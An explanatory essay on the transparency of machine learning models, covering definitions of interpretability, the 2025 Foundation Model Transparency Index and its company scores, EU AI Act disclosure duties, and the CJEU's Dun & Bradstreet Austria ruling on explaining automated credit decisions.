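# Transparency of machine learning models: describing, inspecting, reproducing and understanding them

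## What it means to describe, inspect, reproduce and understand a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. A training procedure adjusts a set of numbers until the function's outputs on the examples come close to the desired ones, so no programmer writes out its rules. Lenders use such models to score applicants, doctors use them to estimate risks, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is built on at least one. A model is transparent to the extent that people can describe, inspect, reproduce and understand it.

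Describing, inspecting, reproducing and understanding a model are different things, though writers on transparency often treat them as one. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, defines transparency as openness in the design, development and deployment of AI systems, which makes their workings "visible and understandable" to the people who deal with them. These two properties are separate, since a company can publish every number in a model that nobody can follow, or keep secret a formula simple enough for a schoolchild to work through.

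### The parts of a model

A model's architecture specifies which quantities it multiplies and adds, and in what order. In a neural network, the calculation runs through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a factor, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and applies a simple function to the sum. The factors and offsets are the model's weights, also known as parameters. Training sets the weights, which together with the architecture determine what the model computes.

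For example, a very small network takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Its two inner units compute h1 = max(0, x + y) and h2 = max(0, x + y − 1), where "max(0, …)" replaces any negative number with zero. Its output is h1 − 2·h2. The architecture is two inputs, two inner units and one output. The weights are nine numbers: four factors of 1 on the inputs, the inner offsets 0 and −1, the factors 1 and −2 on the inner units' results, and a final offset of 0. The inner layer comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Cinar and Gaussier (2020) reproduce it in their teaching slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*. By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page.

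The textbook's weights were chosen by hand, but ordinarily training code finds the weights by working through training data. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on certification from the testing company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, describes training as selecting one function from the class of possible functions that the architecture defines. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, goes through the examples repeatedly in small batches and shifts the weights slightly after each batch. Once training ends, anyone who has the architecture and the weights can run the model without the data or the training code. The data and code still matter to anyone who wants to know where the weights came from or to obtain them again.

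People rarely use a large model on its own. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what a commercial chatbot may add to its language model: hidden instructions that precede the user's question, filters on the output, web search, and stored facts about the user. The language model only computes how probable each next word is, and a separate rule then chooses a word from those probabilities. In one experiment the paper cites, adding a calculator improved a system's arithmetic. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the model or the calculator produced them.

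Developers release these parts in different combinations. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls a system "fully open source" only if it comes with training data, architecture, training code, weights and documentation. It uses "open weights" for systems whose developers provide the weights and the code to run them but withhold the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of the models that people loosely call open source are open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

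### Dignum's three verbs

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Virginia Dignum, then a researcher at Delft University of Technology, defined transparency as the need "to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which AI systems make decisions and learn to adapt to their environment. She also included the governance of the data these systems use or create. Transparency is one of her design principles, alongside accountability, which means explaining and justifying decisions, and responsibility, which covers the role of the people involved. Delft Design for Values' *The ART of AI Design* (2018) repeats the definition almost word for word.

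This definition does not include the verb "understand". Earlier in the same 2017 paper, Dignum described transparency as understanding how systems make decisions and how people use, collect and govern the data. The paper therefore defines transparency in two ways, and a model could meet one definition without meeting the other.

Describing a model means stating facts about it. Developers often do this in a model card, a short document that sets out the model's intended use, its training and evaluation data, and its measured performance. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022) compares such documents to a car's user manual and proposes a companion that would work more like a repair manual. It treats documentation as one route to transparency, alongside reproducibility and interpretability. Readers have to trust the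 developer's description unless they have some other access to the model that lets them check it. Even an accurate description may be too general to be useful. For example, "a network with two inner units" is true of the small network above, but it doesn't give enough information to compute any of the network's outputs.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) count a neural network as a transparent model because its structure can be described mathematically. They also say that designers should be able to give reasons for their choices, though designers often choose the number and size of the layers by trial and error alone. By this definition, a network with trillions of weights is still a transparent model, which is far from what most people would expect the word to mean.

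Inspection means that someone other than the maker examines the model or runs tests of their choosing on it. What they can learn depends on their access. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that outsiders who can only type questions into a product can show that some system is capable of a task, but that firmer claims are harder to support because the product may change. For instance, OpenAI had March and June versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5. An outsider with the weights can test a model that stays the same and see the probabilities behind each word. Michaelov and colleagues also conclude that research into a model's inner mechanism is not possible with closed models and only sometimes possible with open-weight models, since it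 may also need the data or the training code.

Reproducing a model can mean running it again on the same input, training it again from the same data and code, or building it anew from a published description. Winter and colleagues write that every operation of a model, including those in training, can in principle be traced and repeated. In practice, to get exactly the same weights, an engineer would have to fix the random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training) and keep track of rounding errors. Their certification scheme has a looser requirement, that the training method produces models which reach a minimum performance in a statistically significant way. Two models could both meet it with quite different weights. Adkins and colleagues point out that even when the source code is published, results are hard to repeat because of the way models learn.

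The certification paper also distinguishes reproducing a model from understanding it, stating that reproducibility "does not imply any kind of interpretability". A perfect copy of a model that nobody understands is no easier to understand than the original.

### Levels of understanding

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for repeatedly calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from a model after it has given its output. He distinguished three levels of transparency, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

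A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this for the small network in seconds. At one weight per second, reading the weights of Moonshot's model would take close to 89,000 years. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human limits narrow the range of plausible answers. He also notes that a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, may be enormous even though any single case follows one short path through it, so the tree's size and the work needed to reach one prediction are different measures.

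Therefore, no family of models is transparent by nature. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is impossible for a person to understand if it has enough inputs, and so is a decision tree if it is deep enough. Lipton argues that either can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although many people consider linear models readable and neural networks unreadable. The 2026 credit score of the German agency SCHUFA is simple because it is short enough for a person to add up by hand.

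A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. For example, a branch of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with obscure inputs is not decomposable, and linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks. Even a clearly labelled weight can be misread as a fact about the thing it labels. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

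Algorithmic transparency, the third level, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no such guarantee. Algorithmic transparency reveals little about what a finished model does, because one can know exactly how a training procedure will behave without knowing which features of the data the resulting weights rely on.

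Post-hoc explanations include sentences that justify an output, heat maps over an image, and lists of similar past cases. They don't require a simple model, so developers can provide them without giving up accuracy. But they can be plausible and wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second produced verbal reasons for them. The designers trained the second model on human players' explanations, and nothing in that training tied its words to the first model's calculations. Lipton compares this to admissions officials attributing decisions to "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender.

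In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), the philosopher Kathleen Creel considers scientific computing, including climate simulations and particle physics as well as machine learning. She divides transparency differently, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

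Creel's examples show how each kind of transparency can be missing by itself. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute, but they discovered errors in the code only when they compared the results. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes hung from balloons, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal that fault. Climate models accumulate patches that programmers added because they worked, without a principled reason, until it becomes hard to say what algorithm the whole model implements.

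Creel objects to simulatability as Lipton states it, because following one input through to its output reveals only one path through the model, which might be the trivial one that ends in an error message. Knowing the model requires knowing how its parts would treat any input. The objection is strongest for neural networks. Creel notes that someone with the weights of a small network could trace every unit's response to a new image and predict the classification, yet still have no idea why the network classifies images correctly or what each unit contributes. Creel would say this person lacks functional transparency, which covers both the rule a model has learned and the training procedure, whereas Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the procedure.

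Lipton and Creel also disagree about LIME, a popular tool that explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour on nearby inputs. Lipton lists it among the post-hoc explanations. Creel credits it with a partial, local kind of functional transparency, while conceding that the original model never builds such a linear model when making a decision. That concession seems a good reason to follow Lipton. LIME may show a doctor which symptoms influenced a diagnosis, but it does not recover the calculation that produced it.

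### Nine numbers and what they do

The small network shows what the observer in Creel's example is missing. Its four possible inputs give these results:

| x | y | h1 = max(0, x + y) | h2 = max(0, x + y − 1) | output = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who has checked the table has every weight, every intermediate value and every output the network can give for inputs of 0 and 1, so there is nothing left to disclose. But the statement "it detects exactly one 1" is not among the nine numbers. The reader has to work it out by looking down the last column and noticing what the two middle rows have in common.

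Explaining how the network does this is a further step. The first unit counts the ones. The second stays at zero until the count passes one, and the output subtracts it twice, so a count of two gives an output of zero. Someone who understands this can answer questions that the table does not cover. If the factor −2 became −1, for example, the last row would give 2 − 1 = 1, and the network would detect at least one 1. They can also see that the network does not detect whether its inputs differ, even though that description fits all four rows. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs, so two equal inputs of one half give an output of 1.

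When a model has only two inputs, its table is so short that readers can easily overlook the difference between having the numbers and seeing the pattern. The table for a model with thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion rows.

A network may also have more than one correct explanation, although the example suggests only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained slightly larger networks on the same task and searched exhaustively for accounts of how they worked. One network, with two inner layers of three units each, contained 85 sub-networks that could each do the whole task alone, and the units in each sub-network could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. When the researchers started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose states matched the steps, both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159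 ways altogether. None of the networks they trained in this way had only one explanation of the first kind, in which a sub-network is read as logic gates.

It is debatable how far this undermines the account above. The paper's search considered only explanations made of logic gates, whereas "count the ones, then subtract twice the excess" is arithmetic that follows exactly from the weights. But the arithmetic is short only because the network has just two inner units. A short account of a larger network has to simplify, and many simplifications may pass the same tests. The paper leaves open whether that matters, since an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough for some purposes.

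### Openness and understandability

If the owner of the small network locked its nine numbers in a drawer, the model would become secret, but anyone with the key could understand it as easily as before. Openness concerns which parts of a model the owner shares and with whom, while understandability concerns whether a particular reader can grasp how that model's weights turn inputs into outputs. A new licence or a leak can change a model's openness overnight without changing its weights. Researchers can also make a model easier to understand by finding a better way to read it, even if nothing more is released.

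People use "black box" both for models they can't inspect and for models they can't understand. Dignum wrote in 2017 that current AI algorithms are "basically black boxes". Winter and colleagues dispute this common view and call the algorithms white boxes, because a developer can look up every internal value. They argue that a machine learning service is a black box to its customers only because the provider restricts access. But they grant that the number of operations can make it impossible for a human to comprehend the process as a whole. Lifting the restriction would therefore give customers the same full access as developers, and the same difficulty understanding the process. Creel studies only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access, setting aside secrecy and cases where users lack the training to follow what they have been given.

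Describing, inspecting, reproducing and understanding each relate a person to a model or part of one, and claims about transparency often leave out one or the other. "The model is open" leaves out which parts are open and to whom. "Neural networks are incomprehensible" doesn't specify a network or a reader, and the nine-number network is a counterexample. Knowing the general method is also different from knowing the specific model. An engineer may know all about stochastic gradient descent and still be unable to say why a particular trained network refused a loan.

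Openness affects how well people can understand a model, and the effect depends on the model's size. A reader may need only one page of disclosure to understand a short formula. Outsiders cannot begin to study the mechanism of a large network without its weights, and even with the weights they still have to work out how the network operates. The makers of a closed model already have its weights, so they may come to understand parts of it that nobody else can examine.

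## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what AI companies disclose

Outsiders learn about most commercial AI models from their makers' descriptions. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other American universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, published in December 2025.

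### How a company earns points

The index has 100 indicators, each scored zero or one. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and under what rules. For each indicator, the team wrote a question, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer.

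The team asked 23 companies to each submit a report answering every question, and seven agreed. The team compiled reports itself for six others that it considered too significant to leave out, using the companies' websites, papers and other official publications. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 also searched these kinds of sources. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on 8. The researchers reviewed all of its findings by hand.

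Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. Each company then received its provisional scores and had a week for a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The team welcomes such additions because it wants companies to disclose new information, as well as to measure what is already public.

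IBM's transparency report for its Granite family of language models gives the rules for earning each point alongside the company's answers. One indicator reads: "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" To earn the point, a company must give a figure in a suitable unit, accurate to one significant digit. IBM answered that it had used 12 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

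Another indicator reads: "Is a detailed description of the model architecture disclosed?" The description has to be detailed enough for an outsider to build the architecture. IBM linked to a configuration file and its training code.

A third indicator is whether a company discloses any mechanism for detecting text generated by its model. IBM said it had none and received the point, because the rules also give credit for disclosing that no mechanism exists.

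At least a dozen of IBM's points came from statements that it did not do something, did not have the information or could not share it. For instance, it earned three points by explaining that it had no data on how outside customers used Granite. These answers are still useful, since a teacher who hopes to identify essays written by Granite learns that IBM offers no tool for it. But a point is evidence that a company has disclosed its practice, whether or not the practice is good.

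### The scores in 2025

The 13 companies fell into three groups:

| Group | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 15 |

IBM's score is the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these partnerships did not affect the results.

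The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the team kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, adapted others to make 36 more, and wrote 55 new ones. It also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its language model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

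The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and they averaged only 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of about 5 or 6 points, roughly a third of the fall in the overall average. Some of their scores changed much more, in both directions. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

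Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, which is better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

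Companies disclosed least about their training data. Eight of the 13 earned no points for disclosing its size or its mix of languages and subjects, or for giving access to it. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they had used or what their models had cost. IBM's cost about $10 million and Writer's cost $7–8 million. Google withheld its figure for computing power, arguing that the number, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods.

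Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to companies' choices, since IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Choice is probably only part of the explanation. Companies reveal the least about computing power for the models that outside estimates suggest used the most, and a company that spends $10 million on a model may have fewer secrets to protect than one competing at the frontier. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask about a model because they take on some of its risks when they build it into their products.

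A company can release a model's weights without disclosing much else about it. The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight with closed models. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their weights and scored 32 or less, while Writer kept its weights closed and scored 72.

### No points for understanding

None of the 100 indicators tests whether anyone inside or outside the company can explain how the model computes its outputs, though a few come close. A company earns the point for "model objectives" by describing what it wanted each stage of training to achieve, but this doesn't explain what the finished weights do. Two indicators on "model properties" cover size and architecture, but the architecture doesn't explain what the weights do either, since it would be the same if they were random.

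The indicator on "intermediate tokens" covers the text that some models write on the way to an answer, often called a chain of thought. A company earns the point if users can read this text or a summary of it, or if the company justifies withholding it. IBM received the point because Granite can display such text. However, the text is itself an output of the model, and IBM did not have to show that it matches the calculation behind the final answer.

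The Granite model for which IBM gives most of its figures has 8 billion weights. IBM's report contains no account of what any of them contributes to an answer, and this cost the company nothing. It lost its five points for other omissions:

- the overlap between its training data and its tests
- a way for outsiders to repeat its evaluation of safety training
- usage by country
- its largest business users
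- how often it enforces its usage rules

A company could fill these gaps and score 100 with a model that nobody understands. The owner of the nine-number network described earlier would score only a few points for publishing just those numbers, even though a reader can understand that model completely.

The index gives little weight to inspection. Releasing a model's weights earns one point, the same as publishing an organisation chart. The index has several indicators for reproduction, but they are lenient. IBM earned the point for "data replicability" although some of the datasets it listed are its own and not public. The training code a company releases also need not match the code it used. An outsider could learn a great deal about how IBM made Granite and still be unable to train the same model again. Few developers disclose more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined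 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, complained that the first edition really measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. That still seems a fair description of many indicators, including those on monthly users, government contracts and whistleblower protection. Lambert (2023) also criticised the index early on, in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, and later reviewed the 2025 indicators for the team.

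### Model cards and system cards

Much of what companies disclose appears in model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as its filters, and the safety tests the company ran before release. Wan and colleagues found that these documents often leave out basic facts. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, although many publish a model card or technical report.

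Companies decide how much to disclose, and they sometimes disclose less about a newer model than an older one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated classifiers detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. Its card for o3, a later model, gave much less detail about enforcement. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, though the Llama 4 model card does give the greenhouse gas emissions from training, estimated at 1,999 tons.

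### Descriptions required by law

The European Union's AI Act makes some descriptions compulsory, though most of them go to particular readers and not to the public:

| Document | Who must write it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk AI system | The organisation that uses the system |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
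| Information for integration (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build the model into their own systems |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public |

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 13, a provider must design such a system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and the human oversight it needs. This duty comes closer to requiring that users understand a system than anything in the index, but a bank can learn what a score of 0.8 means, and when to distrust it, without learning how the model produced it. The applicant does not receive these instructions, and an individual's right to an explanation comes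 from other provisions.

Article 13 does not yet apply, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

The duties for general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form, where companies record details such as a model's architecture, training process and energy use. The form specifies which entries are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

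The code only encourages signatories to consider making this information public. When Wan and colleagues completed their paper, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary. The index team aligned its data indicators with the official template for that summary and expects scores on training data to improve as a result.

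### Two objections and a reply

In *Reclaiming Transparency* (2023), Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada criticized the draft AI Act for letting providers choose what to disclose without anyone checking it. The final Act partly addresses this problem by letting the AI Office request documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself, though the public has no such power.

The index has the same weakness because its scorers compare a company's statements with the criteria and do not audit its records. For example, IBM reports that it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 Nvidia chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. If all 768 chips had run continuously, they would have reached that total in about 45 days. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for much of the period, but IBM does not explain the difference, and it received the points for both answers.

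Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected more broadly in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can look inside a system without knowing how it behaves or being able to change it. An organisation can hide the important facts in a mass of detail, and people who find them may have no power to act. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software in which a model operates. Granite supports their argument about seeing and knowing, because anyone can see all of its weights and IBM's 100 answers without learning how it produces a sentence.

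But many people need to know things about a model other than how it works. A publisher may want to know whether a company trained on its books, and a city may want to know how much water a data centre used. A written answer is enough for them if it is true. Publishing figures also makes errors easier to find. The discrepancy in IBM's chip-hours is visible only because IBM published all three numbers. Readers can also check IBM's total for training, 5.66 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token, which for 8 billion weights and 12 trillion tokens gives a similar total, 5.76 × 10²³. Nobody outside Google can check Gemini 2.5 this way, because Google does not publish the figures.

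Requests for disclosure can also make new facts public. In the 2024 edition, companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their weights from theft, although they had promised the White House that they would take security measures. By the end of the 2025 round, 8 of the 13 companies in the index had described such measures.

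In 2025, no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from the model's ability and how much from having seen the answers in training.

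## The Dun and Bradstreet judgment: why a formula is not an explanation

Under the AI Act, the bank that relies on a credit score receives instructions for use, but the applicant does not. Applicants in the European Union can turn instead to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. When a computer makes an important decision about someone without human involvement, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation does not define how much information is enough. The leading ruling on this question is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) delivered on 27 February 2025.

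### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to tell CK more than it already had.

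D&B had told her very little. It had given her a score, which indicated very good credit standing, and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had equal weight in the calculation. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, later concluded that this information was very probably false, since it plainly contradicted the operator's reason for turning her down.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had to give CK meaningful information or explain properly why it could not. The ruling became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged this decision in the Verwaltungsgericht Wien. To enforce the ruling with daily fines, the judges had to specify exactly what D&B must hand over, so they appointed a university professor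 to work that out.

### What the expert asked for

The expert listed four things that CK needed in order to follow the calculation of her score:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that D&B had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The intervals matter because a credit bureau might give everyone aged 30 to 39 the same number of points. The expert wanted D&B to state where each of CK's intervals ended and the values of the neighbouring ones. With all four items, CK could inspect the part of the model that had scored her. She could put her values into the formula, check that it gave the right score, and see what her score would have been if she had been older or lived elsewhere.

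She still could not tell whether D&B had used that formula. Many formulas give the same result for one person, so a company could write one afterwards that produced the right number. The expert therefore also asked for a list of at least 100 other people's scores, calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after CK's. D&B would have to document each case as fully as hers and name the client who had ordered the score. Alternatively, the court could pick at least 25 cases from the list for D&B to document.

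This list would let the court verify the formula. It is much harder to invent a formula that fits 25 people chosen by somebody else than one that fits a single person. D&B would have to justify every mismatch in detail. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems that had calculated the scores.

The expert's demands suit a model in which each fact about a person has its own fixed value. In Lipton's terms, such a model is decomposable. A neural network may have no fixed value for a date of birth, because the date's effect on the score can depend on all the other inputs. It is unclear from the judgment which kind of model D&B used.

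### A right to an explanation

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled CK to information this detailed. Lawyers had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people any right to an explanation, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that it did not. Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general who advised the judges before they ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, cited their article but reached the opposite conclusion. The CJEU agreed with him that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it gave.

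The CJEU derived this right from its purpose. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, people can usually give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. The court reasoned that people cannot fully use these rights unless they understand why the decision went against them.

The explanation must therefore cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough. If the operator had received a different result from the one D&B reported to CK, D&B would also have to explain the difference.

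The GDPR requires information to be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU held that a company does not meet this requirement merely by sending someone a complex formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail. A model's complexity also does not excuse a company from explaining it. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the company used.

The nine-number network described earlier shows why this makes sense, since a reader could have all nine numbers and still not notice that the network detects exactly one 1. However, the judges were writing about complex formulas. A formula short enough to add up by hand, like SCHUFA's 2026 score, could itself be a good part of an explanation. Richard de la Tour saw no objection to a company voluntarily disclosing its algorithm along with an explanation.

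The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It left the Verwaltungsgericht Wien to decide exactly what D&B had to disclose to CK, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

### An invented counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation states how different data would have changed a result. Suppose a credit bureau starts everyone at 40 points. It adds 3 points for each full year at the current address, subtracts 15 for each late payment, and adds either 10 or 20 depending on the district. A phone company accepts anyone with at least 50 points. One applicant has lived at her current address, in a 10-point district, for two years and has one late payment.

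| Change to her data | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 + 6 − 15 + 10 = 41 | Refused |
| No late payment | 40 + 6 + 10 = 56 | Accepted |
| Five years at the address | 40 + 15 − 15 + 10 = 50 | Accepted |
| A 20-point district | 40 + 6 − 15 + 20 = 51 | Accepted |

The bureau could tell her that she would have got the contract if her record had shown no late payment, or if she had lived at her address for five years. She does not need the formula to understand this. If the late payment was recorded by mistake, she knows what to dispute and that correcting it would change the outcome. A bureau could produce the same kind of statement for a neural network by changing one input and running the network again, even if nobody understood how the network worked.

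But quite different models can give the same counterfactual explanation. A second bureau might accept anyone who has either no late payments or at least five years at the same address, and it could truthfully tell this applicant the same thing. But the two bureaus would disagree about someone with two late payments and five years at the same address in a 10-point district. The first would give that person 35 points and refuse them, while the second would accept them.

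A counterfactual explanation can also be true but selective. The first bureau might choose to mention late payments but not that a move to another part of town would also have reversed the decision. Under the judgment it would have to make clear that it had used her address, but the judges did not require companies to list every such change.

### Checking an explanation against the model

A person who receives a short explanation usually cannot check it against the real model. The invented applicant cannot run the bureau's model on altered data. She could have a mistaken late payment removed and ask for a new score, but this would test only one of the bureau's statements, and the bureau might have changed its model in the meantime. CK had reason to be suspicious only because D&B told her she had a good score, although the operator had refused her for bad credit. If D&B had reported a poor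 score and explained it just as falsely, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation.

Richard de la Tour thought that people must be able to verify that the information they receive matches the facts and that the stated method led to the result. He also thought that companies need not disclose their algorithms, and he accepted that the information they provide may sometimes not be enough for people to verify this.

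The CJEU did not include his verification requirement in its answer. A company would break the law by describing a procedure it did not apply, but the judges gave the recipient no way to find out. This seems to be the judgment's main weakness. It would have been hard to avoid if all the information had to go to CK, because 100 fully documented scores are not concise. The alternative is to give the affected person a short explanation and let someone else check it against the full details.

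### Trade secrets and inspection on behalf of others

The judgment partly allows for this in its ruling on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

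A few officials or judges can inspect a model on behalf of everyone it scores. If D&B gave them its formula and the comparison cases, they could do the expert's check without showing CK anyone else's data. Their finding would be useful to everyone D&B had scored with the same formula. The GDPR already allows data protection authorities to demand any information they need for their work, and it binds their staff to secrecy.

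However, the CJEU told authorities and courts to weigh interests, which is different from testing whether an explanation matches the model. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien had asked whether a court or authority could do such testing in private. Nothing in the CJEU's answer prevents it, but much depends on whether officials have the time, skill and inclination. The City of Vienna was satisfied with D&B's information even though that information contradicted the operator's refusal. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien also pointed out that if only the authority sees the details, CK cannot use them to argue her own case.

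### Later rulings in Austria and Germany

As of December 2026, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien does not appear to have published a follow-up ruling, so it is unclear whether CK ever received her explanation or how much of the expert's list the court kept.

In a circular of 11 March 2025, twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority warned credit bureaus that a general description of their scoring would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Explanations had to address the individual case, and bureaus that claimed trade secrecy might have to disclose the secrets to the authority. It added that it could fine bureaus that did not comply.

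In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria held that a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. The CJEU had not expressly required disclosure of the weights, although Richard de la Tour had recommended it.

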